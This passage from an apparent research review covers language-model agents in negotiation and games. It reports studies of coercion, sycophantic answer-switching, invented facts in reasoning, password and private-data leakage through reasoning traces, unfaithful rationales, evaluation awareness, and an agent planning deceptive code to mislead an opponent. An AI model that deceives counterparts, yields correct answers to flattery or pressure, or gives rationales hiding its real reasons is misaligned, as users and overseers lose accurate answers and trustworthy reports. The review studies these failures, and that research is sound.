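Most of the breakdowns involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. Smith and colleagues report that it tended to offer a compromise instead of conceding, while attackers tended to hold out for the slot they wanted. The target was willing to meet at a time that suited both users, but it would not give up its own user's interests under pressure. This is close to how a good negotiator should respond to a threat, and it would give attackers who could choose their targets little reason to coerce this model.

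However, the figures don't measure the effect of threats alone. Two of the six attackers were Claude models, which almost never made threats. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17 of its 2,221 coercion runs across the whole study, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. The other attackers usually combined threats with arguments, and persuasion without threats won the preferred slot in over a third of runs. Some targets that appeared to give in to coercion may instead have found the arguments convincing.

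The experiment also varied the attacker's goal without varying how much the target reasoned. It can therefore show that some targets resist pressure better than others, but it can't show that reasoning causes the difference.

### Concession, refusal or stubbornness?

An agent that refuses a threat may be following a sensible policy or may be unable to adapt, and a single refusal doesn't show which. To find out, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the agent's answer changes. An agent that concedes rationally should give in when the threatened harm is large and likely, and refuse when the harm is trivial. An agent that refuses on principle should hold firm even when giving in would leave it better off that time, but it should still accept a fair compromise, which a stubborn agent would reject.

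By these standards, there is little evidence of rational concession. The models that gave in to pointless threats failed its most basic test, and the prompts that corrected them gave them the rule they were missing. Payne's models look stubborn, but their game rewards escalation, so a good player would look stubborn too. The strongest sign of principled refusal is Claude Sonnet 4.6's willingness to compromise over meeting times. When agents acting as reviewers rejected a request in Smith and colleagues' other experiments, they also usually named the coercion and judged the request on its merits. But neither finding shows whether these agents would have behaved differently without reasoning.

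An agent that refuses threats on principle also needs to recognize them, and a threat and an offer can involve the same words and payoffs. Smith and colleagues list a forthcoming study by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, *How LLMs Distinguish Threats from Offers*, which examines how agents reason about the difference.

Suppose a supplier tells a buyer's agent that it will deliver a machine only for \$90, and the machine is worth \$100 to the buyer. If the two have no contract, this is an offer. The buyer gains \$10 by accepting and nothing by refusing. If the supplier has already agreed to deliver at \$80, the same statement is a threat, because the supplier is proposing to withhold something it owes. If the buyer can't enforce the contract, it still gains \$10 by paying \$90 and nothing by refusing.

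An agent that compares only those two outcomes will pay in both cases. To tell the cases apart, it has to consider what the supplier would have done if it expected the agent to refuse. Without a contract, the supplier might sell to someone else, and the buyer would lose a good deal. With a contract, a supplier that would rather sell at \$80 than not sell has no reason to threaten a buyer it expects to refuse. Longer reasoning could help an agent think of this, but the agent could also use it just to confirm that \$10 is more than nothing. Researchers could test this by giving the same model both versions with reasoning on and off. If reasoning supports principled refusal, then with reasoning on the model should more often accept \$90 when there is no contract and insist on \$80 when there is one.

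## Are reasoning models harder to persuade?

Persuasion, which changes what a target believes, can be more effective than a threat, which changes what the target stands to lose. In Smith and colleagues' scheduling experiment, attackers instructed to deceive got their preferred slot more often than attackers instructed to coerce. A target that reasons could check an argument before accepting it, but it could also follow a bad argument to the wrong conclusion.

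Researchers often measure how easily a model is persuaded by its persuasion rate, the share of cases in which the target switches to the persuader's answer. If the question has a right answer and the target already had it, every switch is a mistake. On a matter of opinion, a switch may be a sensible response to a good argument, so a low rate could mean either that the target judges arguments well or that it resists even good ones.

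### Persuasion in pairs

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another. Three of them (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B) can run with thinking on or off, which made ten versions. The factual questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each. The researchers gave the persuader a wrong answer and told it to assume the answer was true and explain why it made sense. The target read this explanation, presented as another participant's contribution, and then gave its own answer as a single letter. They counted only questions that the target had answered correctly on its own.

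The experiment had two versions. In one, the target saw only the persuader's final message. In the other, it also saw the persuader's reasoning trace if the persuader was thinking.

Turning on the target model's thinking lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points when persuaders' reasoning traces were hidden and 10.4 points when persuaders shared them. This compares each model with itself, so it is good evidence that thinking makes models harder to persuade. However, the questions may have differed slightly between the two modes, because a question counted only if the model first answered it correctly in that mode. Asking ordinary models to think step by step also lowered the persuasion rate, but by less.

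The persuader's own thinking had little consistent effect when the target couldn't see it. It lowered the persuasion rate by 8.7 points for Gemini and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 for Hunyuan. Sharing that thinking with the target raised the rate by about 21 points on average, twice as much as the target's own thinking lowered it. Weaker models were generally easier to persuade, but stronger models weren't much better at persuading.

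### Why a trace persuades

A reasoning trace might persuade because it contains good arguments, or just because it makes the message longer. To test which, Zhao and colleagues had Hunyuan-7B, with thinking on, persuade Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without a thinking mode. They kept Hunyuan's final message but replaced its trace with other text, including padding, random tokens and a repeated conclusion, each as long as the original trace, which averaged 362 tokens.

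| Text added to the message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own trace | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Gemini's trace on the same question | 32.4% |

The real trace added 19.5 points, and padding with no content added 16. The rate rose with more padding, from 47 percent at 20 tokens to 67.8 percent at 1,000 tokens.

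A further test suggests that the effect of the repeated conclusion does not depend on repeating it many times. The researchers held the length at 362 tokens and varied how many copies of the conclusion appeared among the padding. Restating the conclusion once gave a rate of about 73 percent, and ten copies did no better.

The trace's content still matters, because the rate was 14 points lower with Gemini's trace than with no trace. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or conflicting reasoning. Gemini's trace may have supported the wrong answer in a way that didn't fit Hunyuan's message, or it may have contained doubts that alerted the target. Extra text seems to help a persuader only if it doesn't contradict the message.

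An agent that treats length as evidence is easy to exploit, since a counterpart can add length without having an argument. But the substitution test used only one persuader and one small target that had to answer immediately, so it doesn't show that reasoning targets are persuaded by padding. The right answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D. Swapping their positions changed the persuasion rates but not the pattern across models.

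### Opinions, chains of agents and a defence

The opinion test used 1,000 claims that a target model could support, oppose or be neutral about. The persuader tried to move the target one step, for example from support to neutral. Models were easier to persuade on these claims than on factual questions.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking also makes targets harder to persuade on matters of opinion, but some of their evidence is weak. In one test, targets rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the change to a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means complete agreement with the persuader. When Qwen2.5-7B was the persuader, Hunyuan moved 0.53 with thinking and 0.87 without. With the other three persuaders, thinking reduced Hunyuan's movement by only 0.04, 0.03 and 0.

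The chain experiments also tested indirect persuasion, in which one agent persuaded a second, which then argued the case to a third in its own words. On factual questions, this relay usually made the argument less persuasive. With Hunyuan's thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B persuaded it 54.2 percent of the time directly, but only 19.6 percent through Llama-3-8B.

On matters of opinion, persuasion sometimes worked better through a chain of intermediaries than directly. Llama-3-8B persuaded the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 10.9 percent of cases directly, 23.5 percent through one intermediary and 31.7 percent through two. Swapping the order of those two lowered the rate to 22.2 percent, and adding a third intermediary lowered it to 21.2 percent. How well a reasoning model resists one agent therefore doesn't show how it will respond when another presents the same argument.

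Zhao and colleagues wrote a defensive prompt instructing the target to find misleading or irrelevant statements in the message, explain why they shouldn't affect its answer, and then decide from its own knowledge. This lowered the persuasion rate for several models. The ordinary prompt forbade explanation, so the defence may work partly by giving the target room to reason. Because every factual message argued for a wrong answer, a target that ignored all messages would have scored perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt can also stop a model from changing its mind when it should.

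### Changing a wrong answer

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both kinds of change. Four small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions, and a simulated user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model was then allowed either a short reply (up to 96 tokens, or 256 for OLMo-2) or a long one (up to 1,024 tokens) before giving its final answer. The Qwen models had thinking mode off, but a long reply left room to work through the question again. The table shows results for short replies first, then long ones.

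| Model and test | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 8.4% → 13.6% | 12.3% → 43.2% | −1.3 → +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 13.0% → 12.6% | 21.8% → 43.1% | −2.6 → +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 3.6% → 3.6% | 21.3% → 49.6% | −0.1 → +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 16.9% → 19.7% | 27.3% → 33.7% | +1.2 → +2.2 |

More room to reason didn't make these models more stubborn. It mostly helped them correct mistakes. Whether the challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If it starts with accuracy $a$, corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

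$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak,$$

which is positive when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B with long replies on MMLU, that threshold is 76 percent. The model started at 66 percent, so it gained.

Counting only the right answers a model abandons can be misleading. When Lee made OLMo-2-7B answer the challenge immediately, it never changed its answer. By that count it seemed impossible to persuade, but it also never corrected a mistake. When it could write a long reply, it abandoned about a fifth of its right answers and corrected a third of its wrong ones.

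### Pressure over several turns

A counterpart can keep pushing after its first attempt fails. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine reasoning models 700 factual questions and challenged each correct answer eight times. The challenges included doubt, insults, appeals to expertise or majority opinion, and suggestions of a specific wrong answer.

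Eight of the nine models were more consistent than the non-reasoning GPT-4o on a score that penalises early mistakes most. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the highest initial accuracy but changed 347 of its 664 correct answers at least once. GPT-OSS-120B changed only 30 of 621. Suggesting a particular wrong answer was among the two most effective challenges for every model, while claiming expertise was generally the least effective. This study compares different models, so the results could be due to differences in training as well as reasoning.

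GPT-OSS-120B resisted these stock phrases, but at low reasoning effort it accepted a trained attacker's claim that scissors beat rock. Models can also be easier to sway on other kinds of question. *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that three reasoning models lost 25.6 to 28.8 points of accuracy on questions involving images after a user said their answers were wrong.

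*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off under the same kind of eight-round pressure. On general-knowledge questions, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 30.1 percent of cases without thinking and 12 percent with it. On a harder set of questions, the rates were 37.1 and 17.5 percent. This is the best evidence that reasoning helps a model withstand repeated pressure.

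In about half of the cases where the thinking model first gave way, it still reached the right answer in its trace before giving a wrong one. In one case, the user asked only "Are you sure?", and the model worked out again that the answer was C, then answered D. With thinking off, the written reasoning reached the right answer in only 13 to 15 percent of such cases. A second judge model agreed with the first about the trace's conclusion in 86 of 100 cases checked and found a different answer in only one.

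The researchers tested whether having the model rewrite its answer to match its trace would fix this, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the first set and 1.7 on the second. They think the model sometimes picks up the wrong answer the user is pushing, because traces written under pressure discuss that answer too.

### Reasoning towards the wrong answer

Sometimes the reasoning itself is faulty. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a suggested wrong answer to each factual question and attributed it to either the user or a Stanford professor. Six models answered with and without chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows how often they adopted the suggestion on questions they otherwise answered correctly, with the rate without chain-of-thought prompting first.

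| Model | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% → 14.5% | 50.4% → 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% → 23.9% | 77.3% → 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |

Written reasoning made five of the models less likely to adopt the user's suggestion, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet about twice as likely to do so. When reasoning moved a model towards the suggested answer, the text often contained calculation errors, invented facts or contradictions that made the answer look justified. On questions of opinion, models left out considerations against the suggested answer.

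False background information can be more damaging than a suggested answer, because a model may build on it. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two small hybrid models on science and language questions preceded by misleading statements, such as a wrong definition of "paradox". One such statement lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 96.2 to 79.9 percent with thinking on, and from 86.4 to 76.2 percent with thinking off, so the advantage of thinking shrank from 9.8 to 3.7 percentage points. With two misleading statements, Hunyuan-7B scored slightly lower with thinking on (62.5 percent) than with it off (63.6 percent).

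Reasoning may also help less when a model has no way to work out the answer. In Jittham's *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), six models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and a user then contradicted each judgment. Reasoning models abandoned a right answer in 17.3 percent of trials and non-reasoning models in 21.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's o3 abandoned right answers more often than GPT-4.1. These are older models, and the paired models differ in more than reasoning.

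### Claims that a negotiator can't check

In bargaining, a counterpart's claims are often more like the hotel reviews than the exam questions. A buyer can't look up the seller's costs and doesn't start with a correct estimate that it only has to defend.

Suppose a machine is worth \$100 to a buyer, who can make one final offer. The seller's cost is \$60 with probability 0.7 and \$80 with probability 0.3. Offering \$60 gains the buyer \$40 if the seller accepts, or \$28 on average. Offering \$80 always succeeds but gains only \$20. Both kinds of seller want the buyer to think the cost is \$80, so both will say it is. The claim therefore contains no information, and a buyer that believes it gives up \$8 on average. The buyer can avoid this loss without knowing whether the claim is true, by noticing that the seller would make it in either case.

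Economists call such costless, uncheckable messages cheap talk. Many real claims can be partly checked. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), agents could pay to verify some of what a sender told them about a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car. Models that were good at persuading were often worse at judging what others told them. A buyer has to decide which claims are worth checking and what to infer from facts the seller leaves out, and neither persuasion rates nor counts of abandoned answers measure how well it does this.

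In a more relevant study, *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some negotiations, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own and a range for its counterpart's. A judge model rated how readily the less informed side trusted claims, from 0 to 4, where 2 means evaluating them critically. The three reasoning models averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, and two Claude models with extended thinking off averaged between 2.28 and 2.61. On this evidence, reasoning models are no more sceptical than the others, although the study didn't switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

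Agents also lost surprisingly little by trusting a misleading counterpart. Informed agents often misled their counterparts, but the uninformed side still got 58 to 70 percent of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that informed agents made concessions towards the prices their uninformed counterparts asked for. Knowing the other side's limit seems to have made them more accommodating. Similarly, the informed car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study gained nothing from knowing what buyers wanted.

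False claims can still enter a buyer's reasoning. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between two different models in which the seller's private reasoning showed that it would gain from the deal, but its message to the buyer claimed the opposite. The buyer then used the false claim in its private reasoning. A single example doesn't show how often this happens or how much the buyer loses as a result.

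The clearest financial harm came from a seller that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to maximize its earnings against an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B. With one training method, the average price exceeded the most the buyer should have paid. The buyer could have avoided this loss by comparing the price with its own limit, without judging whether any claim was true. Both models had thinking switched off to save computing power, so the experiment doesn't show whether a buyer that reasoned would have made that comparison.

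## What does a counterpart gain from reading an agent's reasoning?

Suppose an agent is buying a machine part for an owner who would pay up to \$90, and the seller's cost is \$50. An even split of the \$40 surplus gives a price of \$70. Before its first offer, the agent reasons that it should open low but can go to \$90 if it has to. A seller who reads that can refuse every offer below \$89. If the agent acts on its reasoning, it will eventually agree to \$89 and gain \$1 instead of \$20.

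How much a buyer loses when the seller reads its trace depends on what the seller would otherwise have guessed. Suppose a seller with a cost of \$50 can make one final offer and believes that 80 percent of buyers have a limit of \$60 and the rest \$90. Asking \$60 always earns \$10, while asking \$90 earns \$40 one time in five, or \$8 on average. The seller therefore asks \$60, and a buyer with the higher limit keeps \$30. A seller who can read traces charges each buyer its limit and earns \$16 on average, so the buyer with the higher limit loses that \$30. If the two kinds of buyer were equally common, a seller without access to traces would ask \$90 and lose half its sales. Reading traces would let the seller make those sales at \$60 and keep the whole gain, and buyers would be no better or worse off.

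No published experiment appears to have shown one agent's live reasoning to its opponent in a game or negotiation. The closest is a persuasion study by Zhao and colleagues, in which sharing a persuader's reasoning trace made the persuader more convincing. Studies that put the other side's limit in a negotiator's prompt had mixed results. Claude Opus 4.7 benefited greatly from knowing the limit and other private facts, but the informed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study conceded so much that the same split here would mean a price of \$62 to \$67.

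### Private facts in traces

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often an agent's reasoning contains facts that the agent should keep private. They wrote 20 fictional user profiles, each with 26 facts such as age and health conditions, and asked models whether to share each fact in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table. They told the models to use placeholders instead of private facts in their reasoning.

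The models mostly ignored the instruction to replace private data with placeholders. Six of the eight reasoning models included private data in about half of their traces, and the other two did so in 19 and 78 percent. Even DeepSeek-R1, which used placeholders most often, did so in only 5 percent of its traces. The researchers read 100 traces that contained private data and found that in about three-quarters of them the model had simply restated a single fact. A negotiating agent's price limit is probably at least as likely to appear in its reasoning, because the agent has to consider it before every offer.

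More reasoning can help an agent keep secrets if nobody else sees its reasoning trace, but it can expose them to a counterpart who does. Green and colleagues made three models reason for a fixed number of tokens. Raising that number from 175 to 1,050 increased the share of answers that kept private data private by about 10 percentage points, but it also increased the share of traces containing such data by about 12 points. The models were the same throughout, so the extra reasoning caused both changes. It also led two of the models to withhold more facts that they should have shared.

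A counterpart can see parts of an agent's reasoning even when the operator hides the trace. The researchers searched final answers for phrases that typically open a model's reasoning, and found them in 5.6 percent of answers on average and 26.4 percent for the worst model. Malicious users could also get models to repeat their reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, this revealed at least one private fact that a similar attack on the prompt had not. Replacing private facts with placeholders before the model wrote its answer made answers slightly more private, but also made models about 8 points less likely to share information they should.

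Showing a summary instead of the full trace can still leak secrets. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret and a password in 500 scenarios. The models had to reveal the secret only to users who supplied the password, and never reveal the password itself. When users didn't supply it, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept both out of every answer, but the summaries of its reasoning that Google provides to developers often contained the password. In one case, a user asked for a campfire story and admitted forgetting the password. Gemini refused, but the summary included both the story's title and the password.

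Reasoning didn't reliably keep secrets out of the answers either. Turning reasoning on made Qwen3-8B more than seven points worse at handling users without the password, and it leaked the password much more often.

Sam and colleagues suggest leaving password checks to separate software, and perhaps keeping confidential information from the model. A buyer's operator could similarly tell the agent that its limit is \$75 and withhold the true limit of \$90. A seller who read the trace could then hold out for \$75 at most. But the operator would lose deals with sellers whose costs are between \$75 and \$90, unless someone raised the agent's limit.

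### Limits revealed by offers

A counterpart can learn a lot without seeing any reasoning. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of an agent with a budget of \$3,000 for health insurance. It offers \$2,600, then \$2,850, then \$2,950. The second increase is 40 percent of the first. If later increases kept shrinking at that rate, they would add

$$100 \times (0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + \dots) \approx 67,$$

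and the offers would level off at about \$3,017. An insurer could therefore estimate the budget to within \$20 from three offers.

Rani tested this kind of inference on 3,000 simulated negotiations with limits between \$2,000 and \$8,000. The offer in round $t$ followed the formula

$$o_t = o_1 + (\theta - o_1)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $o_1$ is the opening offer, $\theta$ the private limit, $T$ the number of rounds and $\alpha$ a constant that controls how quickly the agent concedes. Rani assumed that an observer could see the offers, the time between them and the outcome, and trained three prediction programs on past negotiations. They estimated the limit to within 5 percent of the possible range in 82 to 83 percent of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would have succeeded about 10 percent of the time.

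Adding random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, cut the programs' accuracy to between 33 and 40 percent. A program that adapted to the noise did only slightly better than one that didn't. The noise also made negotiations longer and reduced the share ending in a deal from 97 to 90 percent. The average final price rose from 89 to 91 percent of the agent's limit. Rani counts this as an improvement, but a buyer would pay slightly more.

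These simulated negotiators were easy to read because their formula always takes them to their limit by the last round. Language models don't follow such a formula, and one that stopped conceding at a price it considered fair would reveal less about its limit. But long reasoning could give a counterpart a new clue if the model takes longer to respond when an offer is close to its limit.

### Does the trace predict behaviour?

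A trace can contain plans as well as facts. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents need information from each other and lose nothing by sharing it. OpenAI's o3 wrote in one private entry that it would wait for replies before sending any information, so that it could keep what it needed. Such withholding or bargaining appeared in 39.3 percent of its entries, and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. A counterpart who read o3's entry would know not to send its own information first. The study cautions that such entries may justify choices the model made for other reasons.

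Agents' private reasoning also varies with the rules of the game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, letting agents communicate raised the share of reasoning entries mainly about trust and signalling from 5.1 to 14 percent. This shows that the reasoning reflects the situation on average, but not whether one agent's reasoning explains its actions, which a counterpart needs to know.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) changed agents' incentives and checked whether the agents' reasoning mentioned the change. The agents earn credits by completing tasks, pay 10 credits per round for computing power, and shut down if their balance falls below zero. In each round, an agent chooses a package that sets the work and pay for itself and another model. In one comparison, the researchers told some agents that future counterparts would see their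 decisions. They had a model judge whether each agent had given reputation or reciprocity as a reason to cooperate.

If an agent's stated reason explains its behaviour, most of the change in behaviour should come from responses that give that reason. Suppose an agent shares 40 percent of the time in private and 60 percent in public. Half of its public responses mention reputation, and it shares in 76 percent of those and 44 percent of the others. The responses that mention reputation contribute $0.5 \times (76-40) = 18$ points of the 20-point increase, and the others contribute 2. The stated reason would then account for 90 percent of the change.

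The researchers could read the full traces of only one model, GLM 5.3. In most settings, most of the change in its behaviour came from responses that included the relevant reason. But when GLM assigned tasks, it treated a counterpart differently if that counterpart spent spare credits on video games, and the reason wasn't clear from its traces. For the two closed models, the researchers had only summaries and the models' short rationales for their decisions. Those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol understated or almost entirely omitted several changes in its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's were more informative but also missed some changes. Without the full traces, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the summaries dropped the reasons or the models never wrote them.

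A counterpart also can't assume that an agent is unaware of something it doesn't mention. In one condition, the prompt stated that the agents were in an evaluation. GLM mentioned the evaluation or the situation being artificial in 46 percent of responses, and Fable did so in 29 percent. Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. Even a full trace can lag behind a model's internal activity. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube found that signs of exploitation appeared in that activity before the idea appeared in the text.

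A counterpart that only wants to predict an agent's next move may not need to know the reasons behind it. If the buyer's trace ends with a decision to offer \$75, the seller can reasonably expect that offer. But models don't always act on their decisions. In earlier examples, a poker model raised after concluding that it should fold, and Qwen3-32B gave wrong answers under pressure after working out the right ones.

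### Programs that read each other

An agent may want its counterpart to know how it will act, because a promise is worth more if the other side can check it. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this idea in 2004 as *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends this concept.

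Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit it earn 2 points each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This makes cooperation stable in a game played only once, where the only ordinary equilibrium is mutual defection. The program is also safe. It cooperates only with a program that is certain to cooperate in return, so its owner can't earn less than the security level of 1.

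But renaming one variable would end the cooperation. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", avoids this by considering what the other program does instead of how its code is written. It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects unless it finds one. No program can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

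The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, since each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the two copies cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. Their proof uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, for proofs of limited length. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" is such a statement, because a program that found a proof of it would cooperate and so make it true.

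Reading the other side's code doesn't protect every program. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet with the same limit on proof length, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Their rules are the same except that cooperation and defection are swapped, so they have to make opposite moves, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. An agent that cooperates by default can therefore lose to one that requires proof of cooperation.

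The researchers also simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. When programs could identify each other exactly, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. The results of two match-ups depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If the answer is the opposite of what the researchers assumed, 95.9 percent of populations still reach full cooperation.

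### Language models that read and write programs

Language models have to understand source code to use it in this way. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Models answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, with results for immediate answers first.

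| Model | Original code | Code with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.2 → 79.7 | 41.5 → 73.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.4 → 80.1 | 46.5 → 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.8 → 83.8 | 51.9 → 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 → 85.1 | 78.0 → 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 → 86.3 | 72.2 → 81.7 |

All ten models tested with and without reasoning were more accurate with it, so reasoning helps a model predict what a counterpart's program will do. Models that did badly without it improved the most. The test is easier than playing against these programs, though, because the opponent's behaviour is fixed and none of the programs reads its opponent's code.

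Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, and the two new programs could read each other's code as they played. Some agents had to maximise their score. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was allowed to mislead opponents through their code.

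Being allowed to deceive helped agents little, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the deceptive and score-maximising ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and mostly settled on variants of tit-for-tat. They read their opponents' code most in the first stage and relied more on the history of play later. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the agents that simply maximised their score did best. When the researchers simulated selection among the three kinds of agent, score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mix.

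One agent in the Coin Game planned to write a program that predicted its opponent's next move but looked like an ordinary greedy strategy. Its written plan called for a decoy function, bland names and misleading comments, but the finished program had only the bland names. A skilled enough opponent could have worked out from the code what the program did. The plan, which the opponent never saw, described both the method and the intention to hide it.

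In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with opponents whose code was similar to their own. Pairs of these programs, written without coordination, cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves. After both had cooperated, each program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. All the programs were written from the same instructions, so the result shows that models can write code that recognises a similar partner, but not that the code would resist an opponent that imitated one.

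### How much does a counterpart need to see?

Companies rarely let competitors read their agents' code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that get only partial information about their opponents. Each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it could be facing. It cooperates if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, which the researchers call the program's caution. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

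Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. For programs with a caution of 0.8 and information based on how opponents behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information was based on similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact numbers apply only to this set of eight programs, but the results suggest that agents may not need to see everything about each other to cooperate.

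Even a single number measuring how similar two agents are could in principle be enough for them to cooperate. Suppose an agent believes that its counterpart will make the same choice as it does with probability $p$, whichever choice that is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it then expects $2p$ points if it cooperates and $p + 3(1-p) = 3-2p$ if it defects, so cooperating is better when $p$ is above 3/4. This reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice is evidence about what its counterpart will do but doesn't cause it. A player who considers only what its choice causes will still defect.

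*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar they were to their counterpart. For most of the models, higher scores led to more cooperation, although the effect varied greatly. It was much weaker in games with more than two players. Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that random similarity scores worked almost as well as scores based on meaningful comparisons. Models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models. A counterpart that could inflate its score could therefore easily exploit them by appearing similar and then defecting.

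The wording of a description can matter as much as its content. Perrault and Wilder told GPT-5.6 Sol that the other model was a copy with the same conversation history, calling it either a "continuation" or a "fork" in otherwise identical descriptions. Sol usually accepted its own shutdown to get a continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly all its counterparts, so a counterpart would have gained little by falsely claiming kinship.

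### Why a trace is weaker evidence than code

A program's source code determines what it will do against every possible opponent, whereas a trace describes an agent's thinking on one occasion and the agent can still act differently. A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows why this matters. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, and neither randomises between programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

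The argument also applies to reasoning traces. If an agent can write that it will cooperate and then defect, its counterpart sees the same text and responds the same way whether the agent cooperates or defects. The agent therefore gains a point by defecting, and a counterpart that understands this has no reason to believe the text.

A real trace might still give some warning. Suppose the counterpart reads the trace before it moves. It cooperates with probability $r$ if the agent is about to cooperate, and with probability $s$ if the agent is about to defect. The agent can expect $2r$ points from cooperating and $3s + (1-s) = 1+2s$ from defecting, so it does better by cooperating only if

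$$r - s > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the counterpart cooperates 90 percent of the time with an honest agent and 60 percent of the time with a cheat, the agent earns 1.8 points by cooperating and 2.2 by defecting. If the counterpart's rate of cooperation with a cheat falls to 30 percent, defecting earns only 1.6. For the trace to make cooperation the better choice in this way, it has to help the counterpart tell an honest agent from a cheat, and the counterpart has to act on the difference.

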